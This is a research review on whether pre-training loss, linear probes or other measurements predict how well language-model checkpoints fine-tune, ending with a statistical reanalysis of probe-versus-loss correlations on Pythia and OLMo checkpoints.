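L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. After fitting the other constants to small models, a developer can enter the size and data of a planned one. Probe accuracy has no comparably established formula, although Wu and Wei did fit a line relating probe error to size across seven finished Qwen models.

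*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that loss on one dataset follows a shifted power law in the loss on another, across many architectures and training settings, and that the pre-training data largely determines the curve. The relation holds even for datasets on which the model never becomes very accurate. A developer who knows the curve for a training mixture can therefore estimate task loss from general loss.

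This suggests that the unnamed evaluation text affects R² more than it affects Spearman's ρ in the Pythia and OLMo results, just as the choice between loss and perplexity does.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

The main objection is that the second step of the forecast often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported a regular relation between loss and error averaged over many tasks. Individually, only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

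They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. As loss fell, performance got worse in the first group, changed direction in the second, improved with a lot of noise in the third, and showed no visible trend in the fourth. In the fifth, performance stayed low and then jumped, much as it did for Du and colleagues' models on exam questions.

The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, a criterion used because a straight line is easy to extrapolate. Loss may be informative on other tasks too. On a task where scores jump suddenly, loss may still separate models that can do the task from models that can't. It fails at forward prediction there, but could still work for same-checkpoint prediction.

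The text used to measure loss also affected the results. The team compared how well models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. This is a serious problem for comparing models with different training data, but a smaller one for comparing checkpoints from a single run.

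Performance on the same task also sometimes followed different patterns in two studies. On one test of common sense, it rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's study, which gave the models more answers to choose from. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see over the wider range in the first study.

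Lourie and colleagues conclude that anyone using such a forecast must first check that it works for their own task and set-up. They limit the claim to current practice and allow that better methods may overcome the problem.

### Two replies

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute that benchmark performance is unpredictable. Their solution is to leave out the loss. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

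−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 on multiple-choice tasks, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Their main experiments all used 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute alone determined a model's size and how long it trained.

They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Those averages appear to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks, since the errors published separately for those five also average 2.0%. Over all 12 benchmarks, which include code and mathematics, the direct method's error was 4.7%.

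Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, that forecasting in two steps worked far better than forecasting directly. But their direct forecast used a power law, which cannot produce an S-shaped curve, and on most benchmarks only three of their small models had scored above chance. Krajewski and colleagues had 48 compute budgets and a formula that can produce an S-shaped curve. The direct method may just need more models and a more flexible formula.

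Krajewski and colleagues' results support loss as a measurement, even though they reject it as a step in forecasting. When they fitted an S-shaped curve, accuracy followed each measure they tried, including evaluation loss, with an R² above 0.95. When they extrapolated, however, errors in the predicted loss grew as they converted it to accuracy. If compute alone predicts accuracy this well, a developer comparing checkpoints from one run may learn little more from the loss than from the step count. They did not test this, because they used the final checkpoint from each budget. They also note that fine-tuning can change accuracy in ways their formula does not cover.

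The other reply comes from two of the critics. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they were pre-trained on the same data, even when nobody can forecast what those capabilities will be. They cite earlier evidence that this holds across model sizes, architectures and tokenisers. In their own check, models with two different layer arrangements fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss for several fairly easy tasks.

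This is compatible with the 2025 count, because two models at the same loss can share an ability even if it appeared without warning. Loss is therefore enough for a researcher who wants to improve a model rather than forecast its scores, since a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute. The argument fails once the data change. Zeng and colleagues' equal-sized models differ partly in their data, and loss misranks some pairs of them.

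The 2026 study also found limits to extrapolating loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so no regular curve appeared when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size. With 256 combinations, the forecast was accurate. Even then, separate samples of 128 runs gave very different estimates of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The curves agreed near the models that had been trained but diverged further away from them, so Lourie and colleagues advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss alone.

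### Loss-based forecasts in 2026

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to recover information that averaging the loss over tokens removes. It trains a neural network on public checkpoints to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve based on loss. The method also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Some of the improvement may come from the past accuracies, which the loss-based curve doesn't use and which a developer can obtain only by running the benchmark on earlier checkpoints.

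*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) treats benchmark forecasts as much noisier than loss forecasts. Models with similar compute budgets often end up with quite different scores after fine-tuning and other post-training, so the paper estimates only the best performance that developers can attain with a given amount of compute.

Researchers have also tested loss-based forecasts mostly on fairly easy benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming, which require many steps of reasoning. Task loss is hard to use for programming because it needs a fixed set of answers, and a program can be correct in many ways.

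*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines more directly what a model can learn after pre-training. It varied the size of models that read chemical formulas and used between 0.7 and 42.4 billion training tokens. Loss fell steadily as both increased, as in models of ordinary text. But on some downstream tasks, lower loss did not reliably bring better performance, so the study looked for other measurements to predict it.

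## The case that neither reading is enough

Several research groups have found that a model with lower loss can perform worse after fine-tuning. Few of them propose or test linear probes as an alternative. Some prefer few-shot scores, and others measure how a model responds to changes in its weights or how widely its activations spread. When Liu and colleagues did test a linear probe, it tied with a loss baseline. Most of this evidence against loss therefore doesn't support using probes instead.

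### Ranking 50 models of the same size

The worst result for loss comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained 50 one-billion-parameter variants. They fine-tuned each variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. They then tested how often they could predict the better model in a pair from each of five measurements made before fine-tuning, across all 1,225 pairs.

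One measurement was ordinary perplexity on the Pile, a public text collection. Another was span-corruption perplexity, for which the model fills in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. The other three were few-shot scores, which measure how well a variant answers when its prompt includes one or more worked examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each predictor got right.

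| Predictor | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Classifier combining all five | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing on all three kinds of task, and the variant with the higher perplexity was the better one in 62% to 67% of pairs. The few-shot score with documents was the best single predictor on two kinds of task and nearly the best on the third. But few-shot prompting is not a reliable predictor in general, since the score on questions from memory poorly predicted even the results of fine-tuning on those same questions.

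Zeng and colleagues tested the classifier slightly differently. They trained it on pairs from 30 of the variants, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. On the same splits, the few-shot score with documents was correct for 68.7%, 72.4% and 68.3% of pairs on the three kinds of task. Combining all five measurements therefore added about seven percentage points on two kinds of task and almost nothing on the third. Part of the gain came from perplexity, because the classifier could learn that high perplexity was a good sign.

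Even the classifier was close to chance on the 20% of pairs whose fine-tuned scores differed least, though it was right about 90% of the time on the 20% that differed most. It is more useful for drawing up a shortlist, since the best variant was always among its top seven or eight.

Defenders of loss can reasonably reply that ordinary perplexity was not the training loss for most of the 50 variants. Only 15 trained on next-token prediction alone, and the rest trained partly or wholly on other objectives, such as filling in missing spans. Both models trained purely on next-token prediction in only 105 of the 1,225 pairs, or 9%.

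Mixing objectives like this can easily produce a misleading correlation. The variant with the worst ordinary perplexity had trained only on filling in missing spans of text (span corruption). After fine-tuning, it scored 75.3 on commonsense reasoning, while five variants trained on the same data using only next-token prediction scored between 69.8 and 70.9. Span corruption seems to make a model worse at predicting the next token but a better starting point for these tasks. The checkpoints of one Pythia model all have the same objective, so comparing them avoids this problem.

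The reply does not explain everything, though. Those five next-token variants differed only in their learning rate (the size of the steps the optimiser takes), so loss should have been a good predictor, yet the variant with the lowest perplexity had the lowest commonsense score. This evidence is weak, because the gap was only about a point and there was one training run at each learning rate.

Loss also misranks larger models when their losses are close. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared recipes for pre-training a Qwen3.5 model whose final losses were 2.488, 2.493 and 2.496. On every benchmark shown, one of the two higher-loss recipes did best. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter model extra pre-training on Cantonese text at a range of learning rates, and the run with the second-highest loss had the best benchmark average. Both papers tested the models straight after pre-training,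 so fine-tuning didn't complicate the comparison.

Zeng and colleagues did not try linear probes. A probe for each task would have been an interesting sixth measurement, because probe accuracy can be compared across training objectives. They used only the final checkpoint of each variant and left intermediate checkpoints for future work.

### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that fine-tuning the last checkpoint of a training run can be a mistake, even though that checkpoint usually has the lowest loss on held-out text. They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, the collection from which Yao and colleagues took their helpfulness data. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs.

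Before fine-tuning, the model's benchmark scores improved throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

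Fine-tuning can also harm abilities it was not meant to change. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving its score on that task, but the model lost more of its ability with text.

Their explanation is that longer pre-training improves a model while making it more fragile. A simple way to measure fragility is to add random noise to the weights θ. If the noise is small, with mean zero and covariance γ²Σ, the average loss afterwards is approximately

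L(θ) + ½γ² Tr(HΣ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is large when the loss rises steeply around the model's current weights.

Suppose the loss at three successive checkpoints is 3.00, 2.90 and 2.86, and the second term, the loss added by the noise, is 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. The losses after the noise are then 3.02, 2.95 and 2.98. The middle checkpoint now has the lowest loss, although the last one had the lowest before the noise.

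Springer and colleagues found this pattern in models with 15 to 90 million parameters, trained from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more a fixed amount of noise raised its perplexity, and this effect grew steadily. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect, and the turning point came earlier at higher rates.

None of this explains why loss was so loosely correlated with the weak-to-strong results on OLMo-7B. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, whereas the correlations on OLMo-7B probably stop at about 220 billion. Springer and colleagues also saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. The problem would matter more if the comparison were extended to the end of a long training run.

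It is also unclear how much of the fragility comes from the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so a late public checkpoint has both more training tokens and a lower learning rate than an early one. Springer and colleagues removed this confound from their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, but they could not do so for OLMo-1B. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) notes the confound and cites later work by Rofin and colleagues that links the sensitivity of late checkpoints to the falling learning rate.

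If that is right, the problem for loss is just as serious, because a falling learning rate would lower the loss while making the model harder to fine-tune. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) cites a result by Yano and colleagues in which lowering the rate improved pre-training metrics but gave worse performance after fine-tuning. In a related result from its own experiments, averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints improved perplexity on long texts, but the advantage did not consistently persist after further training.

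Changing how models are pre-trained seems to help. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested three ways of steering training towards flatter regions of the loss landscape, including using larger learning rates and shortening the learning-rate decay period. All three consistently improved performance after post-training in models with 20 to 150 million parameters.

These experiments used benchmark scores and perplexity, so they don't show whether a probe would have chosen better checkpoints. A probe fitted before fine-tuning might well miss the same problem, since a concept could be easy to read in a checkpoint that fine-tuning then damages. But if fine-tuning changes only a linear head, the rest of the model stays the same, so its fragility doesn't matter.

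### Chemical models and two failed alternatives

If the problem is fragility, curvature might be a better predictor than loss. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* tested this idea on its models of chemical formulas. Its main test of checkpoints used one small model, with 4.9 million parameters, trained for four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. The researchers saved 17 checkpoints, including the untrained network, and tested each on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's quantum-mechanical properties. For each task, they fine-tuned the whole model and separately trained a linear probe on its frozen activations.

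The loss kept falling, but performance after fine-tuning levelled off early and probe performance tended to get worse. Both peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss correlated with worse probe performance (Spearman's ρ).

Loss was more reliable for comparing models of different sizes. The seven sizes ranged from 60,000 to 204 million parameters, and larger models usually had lower loss and performed better under both fine-tuning and probing. Loss would therefore have looked like a much better predictor in a study that varied only model size than in one that followed a single model through training.

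The first alternative was the trace of the Hessian, which had been a useful indicator in earlier work on text models. In the chemical model, the trace fell along with the loss, so neither reflected the late decline in the probes' performance. The trace's correlation with performance after fine-tuning was positive on some tasks and negative on others. Its fall is surprising because Springer and colleagues had found that sensitivity to noise increases with pre-training. The difference may be due to the chemical model's learning rate, which stayed constant after a short warm-up.

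The second alternative compares gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. It measures how far the gradient for pre-training differs from the gradient for the task, and assumes that a smaller difference means easier transfer. But this distance changed in nearly the same way on every task, even though performance did not. In a two-dimensional plot of the weights, each fine-tuned model stayed close to the checkpoint it started from, and the end points varied from task to task. The plot showed little sign of the common direction that the measure assumes.

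They recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small set of examples from the target task. A linear probe would be one way to do this with little compute, but they measured probe performance as an outcome and did not test whether it predicted fine-tuning results. Probe performance fell while performance after fine-tuning stayed flat. That is a bad sign for using probes this way, but only a mild one for language models in general, because this model was tiny and was trained on the same molecules four times.

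### Solution density

Random changes to a model's weights usually do harm, but some of them help. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, measured how often this happens. They made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and scored the altered copies on reasoning tasks. The solution density for a task is the share of these changes that improve the score:

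density = P[score(θ + ε) > score(θ)]

where ε is the random change. In large models, many of the altered copies did better than the original. The density was higher in larger and more capable models, and a change that helped on one task tended to hurt on others. Improvements were common enough that a developer could try random changes and keep the best ones as a form of post-training.

If many nearby settings of the weights solve a task, fine-tuning should find one more easily. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) develops this explanation by describing each behaviour as appearing within a region of weights, and argues that random changes to the weights succeed when that region is wide. To test this, the researchers tried 300 random changes per noise level, kept the 20 with the highest scores, and retested those on new questions to rule out lucky scores.

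On the word problems in GSM8K, 12 of 18 models showed genuine improvements. Across models and behaviours, density rose with the width of the region. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, no model had any improved copies.

This makes solution density a plausible measure of how easily a model will learn a task, but it may add little to what loss already predicts, because larger and more capable models have higher density and generally lower loss. Testing this would require comparing checkpoints with similar losses to see whether density separates the good ones from the bad. The comparison should include a linear probe, which these tests left out. A probe takes far less computation than density because it needs only one pass through the labelled examples for each checkpoint instead of hundreds.

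### Coverage

In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for many models, the model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle*, a 2025 theoretical paper by Fan Chen and colleagues, therefore focuses on coverage, meaning how much probability a pre-trained model gives to good answers.

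Researchers often estimate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model can have a low average loss and still give almost no probability to the right answer on some questions. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on 90 questions out of 100 and one in a million on the other ten, while model B gives it 0.1 on all 100. Model A has the lower average loss, at about 2.0 nats per question compared with 2.3 for model B.

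| | Average loss on right answers | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.01 | 45% | 90% |
| Model B | 2.30 | 10% | 99% |

Model A has lower loss and does better on its first attempt. But even with 50 attempts at each question, it will almost never solve the ten hard ones, so reinforcement learning will have almost no correct answers to reward on those questions. Model B will solve nearly all of the hard questions at least once.

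Averaging over tokens makes the problem even harder to see. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on one unusual step, and a model gives the token for that step a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.5. The model's average loss on the proof rises by less than 0.01, but the model becomes 5,000 times less likely to write the proof.

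Experiments on robots support the idea. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared checkpoints of models that learn to control a robot from recorded examples. Some checkpoints had similar pass@1 but different pass@k at large k, and those with higher pass@k did better after reinforcement learning. An earlier checkpoint, selected for its pass@k, outperformed the final one after the same number of interactions with the environment, and did so again under a second reinforcement-learning method that updates the whole model.

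The final checkpoint had begun to overfit. These robot models produce an action by starting from noise and removing it in steps. In later checkpoints, training loss was lower at every noise level, but held-out loss had risen at the low levels, especially in situations with little training data. The researchers would therefore have had warning if they had broken held-out loss down by noise level. This counts against relying on training loss or a single average, but much less against using loss at all.

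*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning. It drops training sequences the model already fits, so that the rest of the training concentrates on the ones the model handles badly. The aim is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by improving its coverage, even if another method would reach a lower loss.

Coverage matters less for the reward-modelling task that Yao and colleagues used. Their students choose between two replies instead of writing one, so a good answer can't be too rare for training to find. Coverage matters more for mathematics and programming, where a linear probe might pick out correct solutions that the model would almost never write. This remains a conjecture, because nobody in the robot comparison tested a probe against pass@k.

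### The geometry of activations

A different approach is to examine the shape of the activations without testing whether they encode a particular concept. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tried this on image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026). They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes such as cats and airplanes, then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to classify CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They wanted to predict the probe's accuracy on those new classes.

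Their main predictor was effective dimension. The activations for all pictures of cats form a cloud, and the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends, with each direction weighted by how much it matters for separating the cloud from other classes. A network can do well on ten classes by squeezing each cloud into very few dimensions. But this discards differences between individual cats, some of which might have helped with new classes.

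Across five architectures, effective dimension correlated with accuracy on the new classes at 0.68 to 0.95, and with accuracy on the original ten classes at 0.12 to 0.76.

Chou and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 architectures from a public library, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the dataset the networks were trained on. For each architecture, they predicted which set of weights would give the better linear probe on each of nine other datasets. Choosing by geometry was right in 73% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

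For one architecture, newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered probe accuracy on types of aircraft from 40.4% to 23.0%. Effective dimension also fell, from 11.4 to 9.2.

The two percentages may not cover exactly the same cases. The published 37.22% is 67 of the 180 combinations of architecture and dataset, but no whole number out of 180 gives the 73.02% for the geometric measures. Those measures may have given no prediction for some architectures. The gap between the percentages is large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

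The experiment used probes to measure its outcome, but it also bears on using probes as predictors. An image classifier's last step is a linear classifier on its final activations, so its accuracy on the original classes roughly measures how linearly decodable those classes are. That accuracy was a poor guide to how decodable new classes were. Accuracy on a harmlessness probe could likewise be a poor guide to how a checkpoint will handle a concept that nobody has probed.

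Geometry has given a more mixed picture in language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses RankMe, a measure of how many directions the activations occupy. If σᵢ is the spread of the activations along direction i, and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the spreads, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe is 100 if the activations spread equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the spread is in one direction.

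The researchers fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. With longer pre-training, loss on held-out examples from that dataset fell steadily, but loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or got slightly worse. RankMe, which they associate with greater capability, rose over the same period. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest RankMe would therefore have got a more capable but somewhat less robust model, and could not have detected the drop in robustness from RankMe alone. These results don't show whether a linear probe would have detected it.

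### How much a checkpoint gains from further training

All these measurements describe a checkpoint as it is, while developers want to know how it will change. *No Second Run* (2026) measured the change directly by fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints on different amounts of data. For most models, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data:

score = a + b log₁₀ D

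where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constant b, which differs between models, describes how quickly a model learns.

Suppose that, after 1,000 examples, one model scores 50 and another 46. If the first gains 3 points for every tenfold increase in data and the second gains 6, the second will overtake it at about 21,500 examples, so neither is the better model for every purpose. The study reports cases of this kind and concludes that scores before fine-tuning don't fully show how well a checkpoint could perform afterwards. *The Magic Correlations* likewise found that how reliably performance carries over from pre-training to fine-tuning varies widely.

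This also limits what we can conclude from the weak-to-strong results on Pythia and OLMo, because all of those students trained on 4,000 labels. With 40,000 labels, the order of the checkpoints might change, and the correlations for both the probe and the loss might change too.

*No Second Run* also gives a reason to be cautious about few-shot scores, the best single predictor in most of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons. A model's score on the same benchmark can vary greatly depending on whether researchers prompt it with examples, prompt it without them, or compare the probabilities of fixed answers. On a set of programming problems, the method that gave the highest score changed during pre-training.

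Tests designed to measure generalisation may work better. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a set of toy tasks to choose between checkpoints, and picked one at 4.5 trillion tokens over one at 4.9 trillion. After post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, much higher than the later one. It also outscored other nearby checkpoints and the final one. Further pre-training improved performance on the kind of task the model had practised, but not on other kinds of reasoning.

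Even fine-tuning a checkpoint and testing the result may not be enough if more training will follow. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pre-training, equal to at most 1% of its earlier training data. After identical fine-tuning, the six scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. In two separate experiments, the team then gave all six the same further training, using preferences between replies in one and reinforcement learning in the other, and the models differed widely after both.

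## Whether the probe's lead survives scrutiny

The only direct evidence that a linear probe predicts weak-to-strong generalisation better than loss is eight correlations that Yao and colleagues computed on Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, use its published R², ρ and p-values and, in places, assumed values for quantities the team did not publish.

### How much of the lead depends on R²

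Across the two models and two datasets, R² averages 0.64 for the probe and 0.36 for the loss, while the absolute value of Spearman's ρ averages 0.60 for the probe and 0.52 for the loss. R² is a square and ρ is not, so squaring each ρ before averaging makes the comparison fairer. That gives 0.38 for the probe and 0.28 for the loss. The probe therefore leads by 0.28 when measured on the values and by 0.10 when measured on the ranks. The loss also predicts better than the probe in one case on each measure.

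More than half of the probe's total lead in R² comes from Pythia on CAI-Harmless, where R² is 0.90 for the probe and 0.26 for the loss. Without that case, the average lead falls to 0.17.

It is also the one case where the loss has a larger ρ (0.62) than r (0.51), which suggests a steady but curved relation that a curve might fit much better than a straight line. We would expect this if the loss fell steeply while the earliest students were still failing. In the other three cases the loss has a larger r than ρ, so its low R² is probably due less to curvature than to the students' accuracy not following the loss closely.

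ρ penalises the probe for misordering checkpoints that differ only by noise. That is arguably too harsh if a developer only wants to know whether a checkpoint has got past the early failures, but a predictor needs very little information to determine that.

A variable that only separates early checkpoints from late ones could score close to the probe's best result, which is an R² of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.76 on Pythia and CAI-Harmless. Such a variable could be 0 for the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, where weak-to-strong generalisation was essentially absent, and 1 for the next 35. If the students' accuracy averaged 10 percentage points higher in the later group, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, the variance would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21 between the groups and 4 within them. The variable would then have an R² of 21/25, or 0.84, and a ρ of about 0.79.

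So a variable that records only whether training has passed step 4,000 could do nearly as well as the probe at its best. The accuracies in this example are invented, and someone has to fine-tune the checkpoints to find the dividing step, whereas a probe can be used without those results. But a high R² over this part of training doesn't show that the probe can distinguish between working students.

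### Fifty checkpoints may count as five

The published p-values were calculated as if the 50 checkpoints were independent. But the checkpoint at step 20,000 is a slightly altered copy of the one at step 19,000, so its loss, probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy will be similar to the earlier checkpoint's. The later checkpoint therefore adds much less information than a separately trained model would.

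Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the simplest formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett:

effective n = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a is the first series' lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between each reading and the next), and b is the second's. If both are 0.9, ab is 0.81, and 50 checkpoints count as 50 × 0.19/1.81, or about 5 independent ones. If both are 0.8, the 50 checkpoints count as about 11.

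Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, explain how to test a correlation with this number. If two series are unrelated, the quantity

√(effective n − 3) × arctanh(r)

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The table applies this to the eight correlations, assuming that each covers 50 checkpoints.

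| Model and dataset | Probe, p if n = 11 | Probe, p if n = 5 | Loss, p if n = 11 | Loss, p if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.046 | 0.29 |
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.31 |

With an effective sample of 11, all four probe correlations are still significant, and so are two of the four loss correlations. With 5, only the probe's correlation on Pythia and CAI-Harmless remains significant. Yao and colleagues did not publish the autocorrelations, so we can't tell which columns are closer to the truth. The invented accuracies in the previous example have an autocorrelation of about 0.78. Loss usually varies more smoothly than accuracy, so its effective sample is probably smaller than the probe's.

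These p-values are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that each series fluctuates around a constant level, and the accuracy of the early students climbs. Even without a climb, ignoring autocorrelation can produce many false positives. Afyouni and colleagues compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where any correlation must be accidental. The ordinary test found 40 significant correlations, when chance should produce about six. A more general correction for autocorrelation reduced the number to three.

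A shared trend makes unrelated series even more likely to appear related. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, simulated thousands of pairs of unrelated series, each 50 points long with an autocorrelation of 0.9. The ordinary test found a significant relation in 44% of the pairs, and in 98% when both series also had an upward trend.

Using ranks doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that Spearman's ρ between two unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, does not settle towards zero as the series get longer. Its standard deviation stays at about 0.47, barely below the 0.49 for Pearson's r. Measured against that spread, the probe's average ρ of 0.60 would be only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. The comparison is pessimistic,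 because random walks can drift without limit, whereas accuracy has to stay between 0 and 100%. But the result means that saving checkpoints more often during the same stretch of training would not make the evidence much stronger.

All eight published correlations have the expected sign. Unrelated random walks would produce the opposite sign about half the time, so this is some evidence that the correlations are not pure accident. But a shared trend would produce the same signs, because any two measures that improve during training will correlate in the expected direction. The eight results are also not independent, because they come from only two training runs.

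There is good evidence that many abilities improve together in Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 Pythia training runs, ten at each of five sizes. Benchmark accuracy and probe scores on seven language tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis, both began to improve at around step 1,000. Most of the probe scores were close to their final level by step 10,000, which is only the 21st Pythia checkpoint. A part-of-speech probe might therefore track weak-to-strong accuracy on harmlessness quite well, even though parts of speech have little to do with harmlessness.

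Yao and colleagues included the loss as a control for general progress in training, because it shares the trend too. It is a poor control in a linear comparison, however, because most of its fall comes earlier than the rise in accuracy. A probe for an unrelated concept would be better, since its accuracy is likely to rise and level off in the same way.

### Is the probe significantly ahead?

None of the tests so far compares the probe with the loss. Researchers often just compare the p-values of two separate correlations, a practice that *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (2024) calls malpractice. A proper test of the difference has to account for both correlations involving the same outcome. Diedenhofen and Musch's free software *cocor* (2015) runs several such tests.

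These tests also need the correlation between probe accuracy and loss, which Yao and colleagues did not publish. Suppose it is −0.5, so that lower loss goes with higher probe accuracy. The table gives the p-values from a test that Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin proposed in 1992.

| Model and dataset | 50 independent checkpoints | Effective sample of 11 | Effective sample of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
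| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

If the checkpoints were independent, the probe's lead would be significant for Pythia on both datasets and for OLMo on neither. With an effective sample of 11, the lead is significant only for Pythia on CAI-Harmless, where a straight line seems to fit the loss worst. With an effective sample of 5, it is not significant in any case. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7 between the probe and the loss changes little, except that 0.7 brings the p-value for OLMo on CAI-Harmless just below 0.05 when the checkpoints are treated as independent.

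The probe may still be a better predictor than the loss. It has the higher R² in three cases out of four, and tests on so few effective observations can miss a real difference. But the data are compatible with anything from a large advantage for the probe to none.

The odd p-value for the loss on Pythia and HH-RLHF is a further problem. For a correlation r over n independent points, the usual test statistic is

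t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

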